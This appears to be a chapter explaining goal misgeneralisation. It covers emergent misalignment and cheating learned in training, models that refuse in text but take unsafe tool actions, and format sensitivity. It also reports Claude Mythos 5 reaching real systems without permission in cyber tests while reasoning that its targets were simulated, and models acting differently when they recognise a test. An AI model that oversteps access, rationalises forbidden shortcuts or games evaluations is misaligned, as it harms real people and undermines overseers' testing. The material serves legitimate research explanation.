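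The opposite error can also occur, when a habit spreads to settings where it is unwanted. For example, the company might add a bedtime mode in which the assistant ends every reply by wishing the user good night, and the assistant might start doing this in other modes too.

In both cases, the training data fit both a narrow rule and a broad one. The company wants the broad rule in the first case and the narrow rule in the second, so a tendency to learn broad rules would prevent the first error and cause the second.

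### Safety training that works in chat

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports an example of the first error. A model had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and had then begun to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. The researchers gave it further safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in *agentic* tasks, in which a model takes actions instead of only writing replies.

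In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a similar pattern. They first trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. Earlier research had found that this training also makes models misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The researchers then tried to repair the model with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat.

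After chat training on all 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no harmful or hostile answers to eight ordinary test questions. Such answers were about ten times as common when a system prompt told the model to write its answer as a Python string, which resembled the code in its earlier training. Even then, they made up only 0.41% of answers, so the chat training had removed most of the problem in this format too.

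The difference was much larger when the researchers mixed insecure code and good chat in a single round of training. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt, and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time. Without that prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the examples. A company that tested these models only in ordinary chat could easily conclude that they were safe.

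A topic can have the same effect as a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes containing poison, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave bad answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip.

The insecure code and the poisoned recipes were bad examples, so what the models learned from them isn't goal misgeneralisation. The attempted repair is closer to it, because the chat examples showed good behaviour but fitted "behave well in chat" as well as they fitted "behave well".

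### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Commercial and open models show a related gap when they have access to tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote harmful requests in three versions. The first was plain chat, the second gave the model tools for actions such as changing a student's grade or transferring money, and the third added pressure to comply. The researchers used a program to check each tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as making a transfer with a fake approval.

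They tested five models on 384 such sets of harmful requests. The table shows how often a model refused a request in chat, and how often it then made an unsafe tool call for a request it had refused.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call after refusing in chat | Same, with safety reminders in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
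| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

The third column covers all the system prompts the researchers tried, without the added pressure. Command R appears safest in that column partly because it often didn't use tools at all. It used them for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. It used them for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

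A model can even refuse a request in its text while carrying it out through a tool call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found cases of this in all six models it tested, and still found 219 under system prompts that stressed safety.

Gupta and colleagues point out that most safety training and testing uses text, so models may have learned when to write a refusal without learning when to avoid an action. Their experiment can't establish this, because they tested finished models and did not control the training. The versions with tools also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. Some models might have complied with a few of the requests in chat if the researchers had reworded them.

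The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the models that was stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and which earlier work had linked to refusal. In four of the five models, this activity was weaker when tools were available. In all five, weaker activity predicted unsafe calls fairly well. When an unsafe run and a safe run were picked at random, the unsafe one had the weaker activity 76–86% of the time, depending on the model. Restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, but mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all, so it didn't teach the model to use tools safely.

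Safety behaviour sometimes carries over to new tasks. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained models on tasks that could always be completed safely, but in which breaking a safety rule could earn more reward. Models rewarded only for the task broke rules more often, including in new tasks. Models that also received feedback on safety carried their safer behaviour into new tasks, and adjusted when the user gave them wider permission. The behaviour may have carried over because this training, unlike most refusal training, used tasks that required actions, as the new tasks did.

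### How much can the format alone change?

A change in prompt format alone can affect how well a model performs. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tried ten formats for each of 53 tasks, varying details such as capital letters and the punctuation after "Answer". The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, but the largest, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so changing the format could reverse which of two models scored higher.

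More recent models have the same weakness. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separated the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters, including commas and hash signs, on the MMLU exam questions.

| Model | Gap between best and worst separator |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 points |
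| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 points |

GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?". The "?" was an unusually bad choice, since the model averaged 69.3% over all the separators. A larger model did not reliably narrow the gap between separators, which on a test of common sense was 40 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 29.1 for the 8B version. Telling the model which separator the prompt used helped, raising Qwen's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

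The size of the effect varies greatly between models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) varied the prompts for a task in which models judged whether a film review was positive or negative. The difference in accuracy between the best and worst prompts was 2.8 points for Qwen-2.5-3B and 91.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The second model's accuracy with its worst prompt must therefore have been below 9%, although guessing would have scored about 50%. Such a low score may mean that the model stopped giving its answer in the expected form, which would be a capability failure and not a wrong goal.

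Some tests find little sensitivity to changes in a prompt. *EconEvals* (2025) gave six large models 36 versions of a question that measured patience in economic decisions. The versions differed only in a person's name, and the models' scores changed relatively little. But a new name alters a prompt less than a new layout does, and the test measured the models' preferences rather than their accuracy.

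Developers also have to consider the *chat template*, the fixed markers that separate a user's messages from the assistant's replies. An assistant's later training usually includes these markers in every conversation. *As a Language Model* (2026) found that switching the template on and off changed how a model referred to itself, even though its weights stayed the same.

The template can also affect how quickly a model loses its safety behaviour in further training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) studies *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The smaller model became useful faster with the chat template than without it, but it also lost its safety behaviour faster.

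### When a cue triggers the wrong behaviour

Most of these experiments measured whether a model performed worse in an unfamiliar format. A familiar format can cause a different problem by triggering a behaviour that usually accompanied it in training. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how developers assemble training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. If all the prompts in the coding collection are formal, for example, a model may learn to produce code whenever someone writes formally.

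When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 13. It could evidently do the sum, but something about the question seems to have triggered the habit of correcting people. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 turned a list of suggestions, such as going for a walk if it was sunny, into a computer program. Correcting mistakes and writing code are both wanted behaviours, but neither suited these prompts.

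Murray and colleagues found these cases with an automated search. It generated prompts with different features, kept the ones that produced the worst replies, and combined their features into new prompts. They then examined 75 of the resulting prompts for each model and type of mistake. All 75 caused unjustified refusals in GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 1% did in Claude Opus 4.5. These figures don't show how often ordinary users would see the mistakes, because the search selected prompts that caused them.

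The errors were fairly robust, though. When the researchers reworded the most successful prompts in 20 ways and collected 100 replies to each version, the average failure rate was usually still in the tens of percent. For the commercial models, they could only infer that the training data were responsible. Tülu 3 is an open model with public training data, so they were able to trace many of its failures to simple patterns in those data.

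### ChatGPT's goblins

In the best-documented public case of a habit spreading beyond its setting, OpenAI's models kept comparing things to goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first noticed the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. OpenAI was investigating users' complaints that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" several times asked colleagues to check for them too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the words were still not common enough to seem alarming.

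Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a link to a personality called Nerdy, which users could select in ChatGPT's settings. Its system prompt asked for an enthusiastic, playful mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

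A playful prompt might produce some goblins without any special training. To find out whether training had strengthened the habit, OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to examine responses the model had generated during reinforcement learning, comparing those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with others for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the responses with those words.

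The reward explained the goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but a third of all goblin mentions came from responses without that prompt. OpenAI had applied the reward only to training conversations that used it, so it tracked how often creature words appeared during training in samples with and without the prompt. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both.

A habit can grow at the same relative rate in two groups and still be much more common in one of them. Suppose 10% of Nerdy responses and 0.1% of other responses mentioned a goblin at first. If both rates doubled, to 20% and 0.2%, goblins would still be 100 times as common in Nerdy responses. But because there are so many more responses outside Nerdy, even a small rate could produce a lot of goblins there.

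OpenAI also describes a loop that could have spread the habit further. The reward favoured playful responses, some of which mentioned creatures, so the model began to mention creatures more often. Some of its responses were then used for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate given responses, and this made it still more likely to mention creatures. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal habits, but most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

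OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The withdrawal removed the prompt that produced most of these mentions, but didn't change what the model had learned. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out examples containing them.

These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did after the withdrawal. When employees noticed the habit in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the model was never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question. OpenAI also published a command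 that users can run to remove the instruction.

### Was it goal misgeneralisation?

The goblins are only partly a case of goal misgeneralisation, because the reward was flawed. OpenAI wanted a playful and curious personality, but the reward gave extra credit for particular words, so under the Nerdy prompt the model was doing what it had been rewarded for.

A reward that applies in only one setting does not train the model to behave differently elsewhere. The rules "mention goblins when the prompt asks for Nerdy" and "mention goblins" would have earned the same Nerdy reward, because that reward never applied to other conversations. The habit might therefore have spread to those conversations in the same way even if OpenAI had wanted Nerdy to talk about goblins and every score under the Nerdy prompt had been correct.

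OpenAI's evidence for this transfer is good but incomplete. The parallel growth could also have come from something else in the training that encouraged playful language under every prompt. Ruling this out would require a comparison model trained without the Nerdy reward, which OpenAI's account doesn't include. The account also doesn't show how much of the spread came from the reinforcement learning itself and how much from reusing the model's responses for fine-tuning.

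### What makes a habit spread?

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied how such habits spread under controlled conditions. They trained small language models to show one of four behaviours: mentioning goblins, agreeing with users' wrong answers, cheating on programming tests or reasoning more briefly. For each behaviour, they trained a separate model under each of 15 system prompts and tested it under the others. With two base models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, this gave 120 trained models.

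The researchers measured how narrow a habit was by subtracting its average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. In one experiment, they trained models to mention goblins under the common prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Llama then mentioned goblins in 60.1% of responses under this prompt and 50.5% under others, a gap of only 9.6 points. When the training used some more unusual prompts, the habit appeared mostly under the training prompt.

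Zhao and colleagues propose that a model's default persona, which is how it behaves without a system prompt, influences its behaviour under every prompt. If the training prompt produces a persona close to the default, training changes the default too, and the habit spreads to other prompts. With a more distinctive prompt, training mostly changes behaviour under that prompt.

Before the training, they tested this by comparing the models' internal activity under each prompt with their activity without a system prompt. The greater the difference, the narrower the habit tended to be after training. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

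The researchers also changed this difference deliberately. After they taught Qwen to cheat on programming tests under a prompt called Competitor, its cheating rate was 34.6 points higher under that prompt than under others. They then started again, but first trained the model to respond to ordinary web text under the Competitor prompt as it would with no system prompt. After this step, teaching it to cheat under Competitor produced a gap of only 2.0 points. The first stage contained no cheating, so it changed how widely the later habit spread without teaching the habit itself.

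These results don't fully explain ChatGPT's goblins. One of the prompts, Playful Mentor, sounds much like Nerdy, but the goblin habit Qwen learned under it hardly spread, with a gap of 61.9 points. OpenAI used a much larger model and reinforcement learning, which may account for the difference. Reusing the model's responses may also have mattered. If OpenAI put Nerdy responses into the fine-tuning data without the Nerdy prompt, it would have taught the model to mention goblins by default. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the prompt with those examples.

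### Keeping a habit in its place

Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to stop a habit from spreading. During training, they added a penalty for changing the model's responses when it had no system prompt:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + E_x[D_KL(f₀(· | s₀, x) ‖ f_θ(· | s₀, x))]

Here L_task measures how badly the model performs the behaviour under the training prompt. The model before training is f₀, the model during training is f_θ, s₀ is the default context with no system prompt, and x is a user's message. D_KL measures how much the two models' probabilities for a response differ, and E_x averages over messages. Training therefore lets the model learn the habit under the training prompt but penalises changes to its default behaviour.

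| Model | Penalty | Goblins under training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The penalty applied only to conversations without a system prompt, but it also kept goblins out of conversations under many other prompts. The researchers then tried a version of the penalty in reinforcement learning, training Qwen on programming problems with a test it could cheat. Without the penalty, Qwen cheated in 42–55% of responses, depending on the prompt. The penalty reduced this to at most 0.2%, even under the training prompt, and Qwen kept most of its improvement at solving the problems. The researchers suggest that the penalty made Qwen less likely to try cheating, so the reward had little cheating to reinforce.

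The company could use such a penalty to keep "good night" in bedtime mode. But if it trained the assistant to notice tiredness only under a wellbeing prompt, the same penalty could stop this behaviour from spreading to other conversations, even though the company wants it there. The company would therefore have to decide before training where each behaviour belongs.

Zhao and colleagues tested only contexts set by a fixed system prompt. They leave open whether their findings apply to less explicit contexts, such as those that develop over several messages. Conversation length is one such context, and so is the time of day if the assistant has to infer it from what users write.

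## How can you find out which rule a model has learned?

To find out which rule a model has learned, developers have to test it on cases in which the possible rules call for different behaviour. They can do this in seven steps:

1. Write down the intended rule and the rival rules that would also have scored well in training.
2. List the features that varied together in training.
3. Build test cases that combine those features in every way, including combinations that were rare or missing in training.
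4. Measure the model's behaviour separately for each combination.
5. Check that the model still has the skills the task requires.
6. Look for the cause in the training data or the reward.
7. After a repair, repeat the whole test with new cases.

### Choosing the cases

Suppose some users complain that the rest assistant tells them to go to bed when they are wide awake. The company suspects the clock rule, but the complaints would also fit "suggest rest when the user writes 'good evening'", "suggest rest in long conversations" and "suggest rest to everyone".

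The company can work out how well each rival rule would have done in training. The clock rule was right in 98% of the 10,000 conversations. Suppose 40% of the people who wrote at night began with "good evening", and nobody did by day. A rule based on the greeting would have been right for 1,960 of the 4,900 tired users at night, 60 of the 100 rested users at night, all 4,900 rested users by day and none of the tired users by day, a total of 6,920 conversations, or 69%. An assistant that relied on the greeting alone would have lost a lot of reward, so it makes sense to test the clock first. The greeting might still have a small influence alongside another feature.

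*Crossing* two features means combining every value of one with every value of the other. Crossing night and day with tired and rested gives four groups, or cells. Each additional two-valued feature doubles the number of cells, so six features would need 64 cells, or 12,800 prompts at 200 per cell. To keep the test manageable, the company can cross only the most likely features and vary the others at random, so that long conversations, for example, are about equally common in every cell.

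It should also use the same messages at both hours. If a user writes "I've been up for twenty hours and keep losing my place", the company can give the assistant that message once with the clock at 14:00 and once at 23:00. Then a consistent difference between the replies can't come from the wording.

### Reading the grid

Suppose the company runs 200 prompts in each cell, and the assistant suggests rest at the following rates. All the numbers are invented.

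| | Night | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Tired user | 97% | 8% |
| Rested user | 90% | 3% |

The average effect of each feature is the change in the rate when only that feature changes:

hour: [(97 − 8) + (90 − 3)] / 2 = 88 points

tiredness: [(97 − 90) + (8 − 3)] / 2 = 6 points

Under the intended rule, the hour would have an effect of 0 and tiredness an effect of 100. This assistant mostly follows the clock.

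The company also needs to know how far these rates could be off by chance. The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured rate and the rate that an unlimited number of similar prompts would give. For the 90% cell it is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) ≈ 0.021

or about 2 points, so the true rate probably lies between 86% and 94%. The standard error of each average effect is about 1.7 points if the company treats the cells as independent, and using the same messages at both hours would usually make the hour's smaller. The effect of tiredness is therefore small but probably real, somewhere between 3 and 9 points. Tiredness seems to matter slightly more at night (7 points) than by day (5 points), but a gap of 2 points is well within the range of chance.

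One overall score would hide all this, because the same behaviour could look correct, random or slightly flawed depending on which average the company chose. The assistant suggests rest in 49.5% of the 800 prompts, close to the 50% that the intended rule would produce. It does what the intended rule requires in 53% of them, which looks like guessing. If the company weighted the cells as in the training data, that score would be 95%, which looks like a minor weakness.

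Differences between cells are also more robust than any single rate. If the company used a language model to count the suggestions and it missed one in ten, every rate would be too low, but the effect of the hour would still be 79 points.

### Competence, cause and repair

The grid doesn't show whether the assistant can recognise tiredness, but the company can test this by giving it the same messages and asking whether each writer seems tired. If it is right 95% of the time, it has the skill but doesn't use it when deciding what to suggest. If it is right about half the time, it never learned the skill, which Shah and colleagues would call a capability failure. The assistant's proxy return, the share of replies that fit the clock rule, is 91% in the two cells where the rules disagree, so it is not replying at random.

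The company can look for the cause by comparing the training scores of replies that suggested rest with those of replies that didn't, much as OpenAI did with the word "goblin". If raters gave high scores to unnecessary suggestions, the reward was wrong. If every score was correct, the lopsided mix of conversations is more likely to be the cause. Either finding is only a correlation. The company would have to confirm the cause by retraining the assistant from the same starting point with only the suspected cause changed, and do so several times because training runs vary.

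After a repair, the company should retest every cell, including those nobody complained about. Suppose it trains the assistant on rested users at night and then gets these results, also invented:

| | Night | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Tired user | 96% | 7% |
| Rested user | 5% | 3% |

The complaints would stop, because rested people would no longer get the suggestion. But the assistant would have learned to suggest rest only to people who are tired at night. Exhausted people who write in the daytime would still not get the suggestion, and they would be unlikely to complain about that. The company would also need new prompts for the retest, since the assistant may have learned the old ones if they were part of the repair.

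### Did ChatGPT write less in December?

An effect of 88 points would be obvious with ten prompts per cell. Smaller effects are much easier to get wrong, as a well-known claim about ChatGPT shows.

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, giving short answers or leaving them to finish the work. OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the change was unintentional. One user suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December, according to Science Times (2023).

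Rob Lynch tested this idea on GPT-4 Turbo. He gave it the same programming task 954 times, with a system prompt that set the date in May for half the runs and in December for the other half. Willison reproduces his figures, which give an average response length of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, apparently in characters. The difference is 4.9%, which Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* rounds to 5%. Lynch reported a p-value below 0.00000023. A *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the month made no difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if it is below 0.05.

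Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, could not reproduce the result with 240 answers. The Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, a weak second-hand source, also mentions an attempt with 80 answers per month that gave a p-value of about 0.089.

Whether these failures count against Lynch depends on the sample size. His p-value corresponds to a difference of about 5.2 standard errors, which makes the standard error about 41. The standard deviation of individual answers, or how much their lengths typically varied, was then about

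41 / √(2 / 477) ≈ 630

From this it is possible to estimate how likely each test was to detect a real difference of 212.

| Test | Answers per month | Reported result | Chance of a significant result if the true difference were 212 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynch | 477 | p < 0.00000023 | Over 99% |
| Attempt described by Ximalaya Technology Team | 80 | p ≈ 0.089 | About 57% |
| Arawjo | 240 | Not significant | About 96% |

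The attempt with 80 answers was too small to be conclusive, because it would have missed a real difference of this size more than 40% of the time. P-values also vary a lot between studies, and Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* explains that 0.005 in a first study is entirely compatible with 0.19 in a replication. Arawjo's test is better evidence against the claim if he collected 240 answers for each month. If 240 was the total, he had about a 74% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

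Arawjo also objected that the lengths were not normally distributed, which he thought made Lynch's *t-test* (a standard comparison of two averages) invalid. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that Arawjo used a more suitable test and found no significant difference. But the average of 477 answers usually follows a normal distribution closely even when individual answers don't, so the choice of test probably doesn't explain Lynch's tiny p-value.

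The computer scientist Matei Zaharia told CIO Dive that the difference was small and could well be due to chance. The p-value is so low that random variation among the 954 answers is unlikely to explain the difference. But Lynch used only one task and one pair of system prompts. The difference might have disappeared or reversed with another task or wording, and Lynch could not have found this out by repeating the same prompt thousands of times. For a claim about how ChatGPT behaves in December, the number of different tasks matters as much as the number of answers.

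Comparing two dates also can't establish a seasonal pattern. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested models with every date in 2024, changing the date from 26 to 27 June swapped the top two models on the MMLU exam questions. They measured accuracy, not length, but a model that reacts arbitrarily to dates would probably show some difference between almost any two dates.

Repeated testing makes such differences easy to find. If the month has no effect, about three of the 66 pairwise comparisons between twelve months will still be significant by chance. A researcher who checks results ten times at equal intervals as they come in, and stops at the first significant one, will find a false effect about 19% of the time instead of 5%. The 27 correlations between date and accuracy that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues calculated were mostly close to zero, but they ranged from −0.40 to 0.53. Someone who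 had tested only the model and question set that gave 0.53 might have concluded that the model improves as the year goes on.

*Preregistration* reduces this risk. Before collecting data, researchers record their hypothesis, what they will measure, how many cases they will use and how they will analyse them. Lynch could have specified which months to compare, several tasks to test, and whether to count characters or words. The rest company could commit to 200 prompts per cell, a definition of what counts as a suggestion, and a threshold, such as 10 points, above which it will treat the effect of the hour as a fault. It could still explore the results afterwards, but it would need new data to confirm anything it found that way.

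The complaints are poor evidence for the December theory. One that Science Times describes dates from the day after Thanksgiving, in November. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model should now be much less lazy (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). December was over by then, but OpenAI had also said it was looking into a fix, so an improvement would fit either explanation.

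### Looking inside the model

Behavioural tests show which features change a model's output. *Interpretability* research studies activity inside the network and can help show how a feature changes the output.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the simulated mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese near the top right corner. The researchers tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the corner and cheese somewhere else, and it reached the cheese in about 71% of them. They could predict its choice 82% of the time from three measures of distance, and it was more likely to go for nearby cheese. The mouse had apparently learned to seek both the corner and the cheese, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued.

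The researchers then looked inside the network for a representation of the cheese. About halfway through, the network represents the maze in 128 grids of numbers, called channels. In 11 of these, the high values marked the position of the cheese. A network can represent something without using it, so this correlation did not show that the channels affected the network's behaviour.

To test whether the channels affected the mouse's choice, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, though they seem to carry some other information too.

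The researchers could also often steer the mouse to a place without cheese by changing one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers did not find.

The company could try something similar with the rest assistant by looking for internal activity that differs between night and day, then copying the daytime activity into a conversation at 23:00 without changing the text. If the assistant stopped suggesting rest but could still tell who was tired, the replaced activity would be a likely cause of the habit. The company would first have to suspect that the hour mattered, just as Mini and colleagues knew to look for cheese. A large language model is also much harder to study than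 the mouse's network, which had only 3.5 million parameters.

### Tracing behaviour back to training

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth.

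In July, it said that the models appeared to act as they did because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation because the explanation was based on what the models wrote in their reasoning. It then tested the explanation by editing the record of each incident and letting the model continue from there, which is a form of crossing.

At one decision point for one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic added evidence that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the evidence. Its stated belief therefore had little influence on its behaviour at that point, although it abandoned its original plan in every run when a message stated unambiguously that the system was real.

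Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on a different feature, which was whether it appeared to have permission. It acted against a real company's system in about 69% of unedited runs and 67% of runs with extra evidence that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit instruction reduced it to zero.

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise real systems. It showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reasoned that the evidence came from real systems for only about 1% of its actions, and described it as simulated for 72%. The model could evidently recognise real systems but mostly failed to do so in context. Part of the gap may come from asking the copies directly, since the model's reasoning during the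 incident didn't address the question for the remaining 27% of actions.

Anthropic then looked in training for the source of this *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It found no single root cause, but it did find milder forms, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, in roughly 2–4% of training episodes. In Mythos 5 the rate fell from 3.4% early in reinforcement learning to 2.0% late, and in other models it fell or stayed about level. If the reward had been strengthening the habit, the rate should have risen.

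This evidence is indirect, because the milder forms may have little to do with the severe one. Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 finished training with almost the same rate of mild cases, about 2.5%, but Opus 4.6 did much worse in a separate test of severe biased reasoning.

One of Anthropic's hypotheses is that a model may learn to conclude "this is a simulation" whenever it is uncertain, a habit that closely resembles the time-of-day habit. Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place in simulations, so this conclusion is usually right during training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used the simulation to justify reckless or dishonest behaviour, mainly in faulty computer tasks where the intended solution was unavailable.

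The figures don't fully support this explanation of why Mythos 5 was worse than other models. In the group of tasks where the behaviour was concentrated, its rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. Claude Opus 5 had a higher late rate, 0.21%, yet it reasoned with much less bias in Anthropic's tests.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed the model's training. Anthropic continued training a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning, adding more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. Some of these tasks were impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting that. Language models then scored its reasoning for bias from 1 (best) to 10.

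| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Midway through reinforcement learning | About 5.2 |
| After further training with more of these tasks | About 2.8 |
| Mythos 5 as released | About 4.1 |

Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. The experiment supports the view that the extra tasks reduce biased reasoning, but it doesn't necessarily show what caused the bias originally. The two versions may also have differed in other ways, in which case the comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. For example, the final training of Mythos 5 also included a new penalty for unnecessary questions.

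Anthropic's interpretability tools added only weak evidence. One describes a model's internal activity in sentences, but these can include made-up details. Another gives scores only for single words. Anthropic puts most trust in reading a model's reasoning and asking it questions, because researchers have the most experience with those methods. But both depend on the model reporting its reasons accurately. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27% when the question described the answer as private.

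### Unlisted rules and recognisable tests

A crossed test provides little information about features that nobody crossed. The company can look for some of them by examining the exceptions. In the first grid, 20 of the 200 rested users at night got no suggestion. If half the conversations in that cell were short but 18 of those 20 were short, conversation length probably matters too. This would not work for a feature that was the same in all 800 prompts. If every prompt was in English, for instance, the test could not show whether the assistant behaves differently in Spanish.

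The test can be one of these constant features. If all the test prompts are tidy and direct, the assistant may respond to that style and behave differently with real users. A more capable model may also detect that it is being tested, which can make its behaviour look better or worse than normal.

Anthropic met this problem when it recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic could not rule out that the simulation exaggerated what they would do with real systems. Anthropic was also cautious about the absolute rates because its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour.

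The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported a similar incident in its tests of Mythos 5. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a follow-up investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model often justified its actions by wrongly reasoning that the people affected were simulated. It frequently went ahead even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

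The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports two further tests from this investigation. When the researchers edited the model's notes to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, the model attacked just as often. It also never wrongly argued that a simulated target was real, whereas honest confusion would probably have produced some errors in each direction.

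Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

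The rest company could check for this by crossing realism with the other features. It could put some prompts in the middle of long, untidy conversations like those of real users, present others as obvious test questions, and compare the rates. With users' permission, it could also sort a sample of real conversations into the same four cells. If the assistant suggested rest to 5% of rested people at night in the test but to 60% in ordinary use, the company would know that its test prompts lacked something that affects the assistant's behaviour.

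## How far does varying the training contexts prevent the error?

Once the company knows that its assistant relies on the hour, it can retrain it on conversations in which the hour doesn't predict whether the user is tired. If tired and rested users are equally common both at night and by day, guessing from the hour is right only half the time, so the assistant must use other evidence to score well.

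The company could get such conversations by recruiting people who work nights, or by writing them. It could also keep its 10,000 conversations and change only the time given with each one.

### More cases, shuffled hours or no hours

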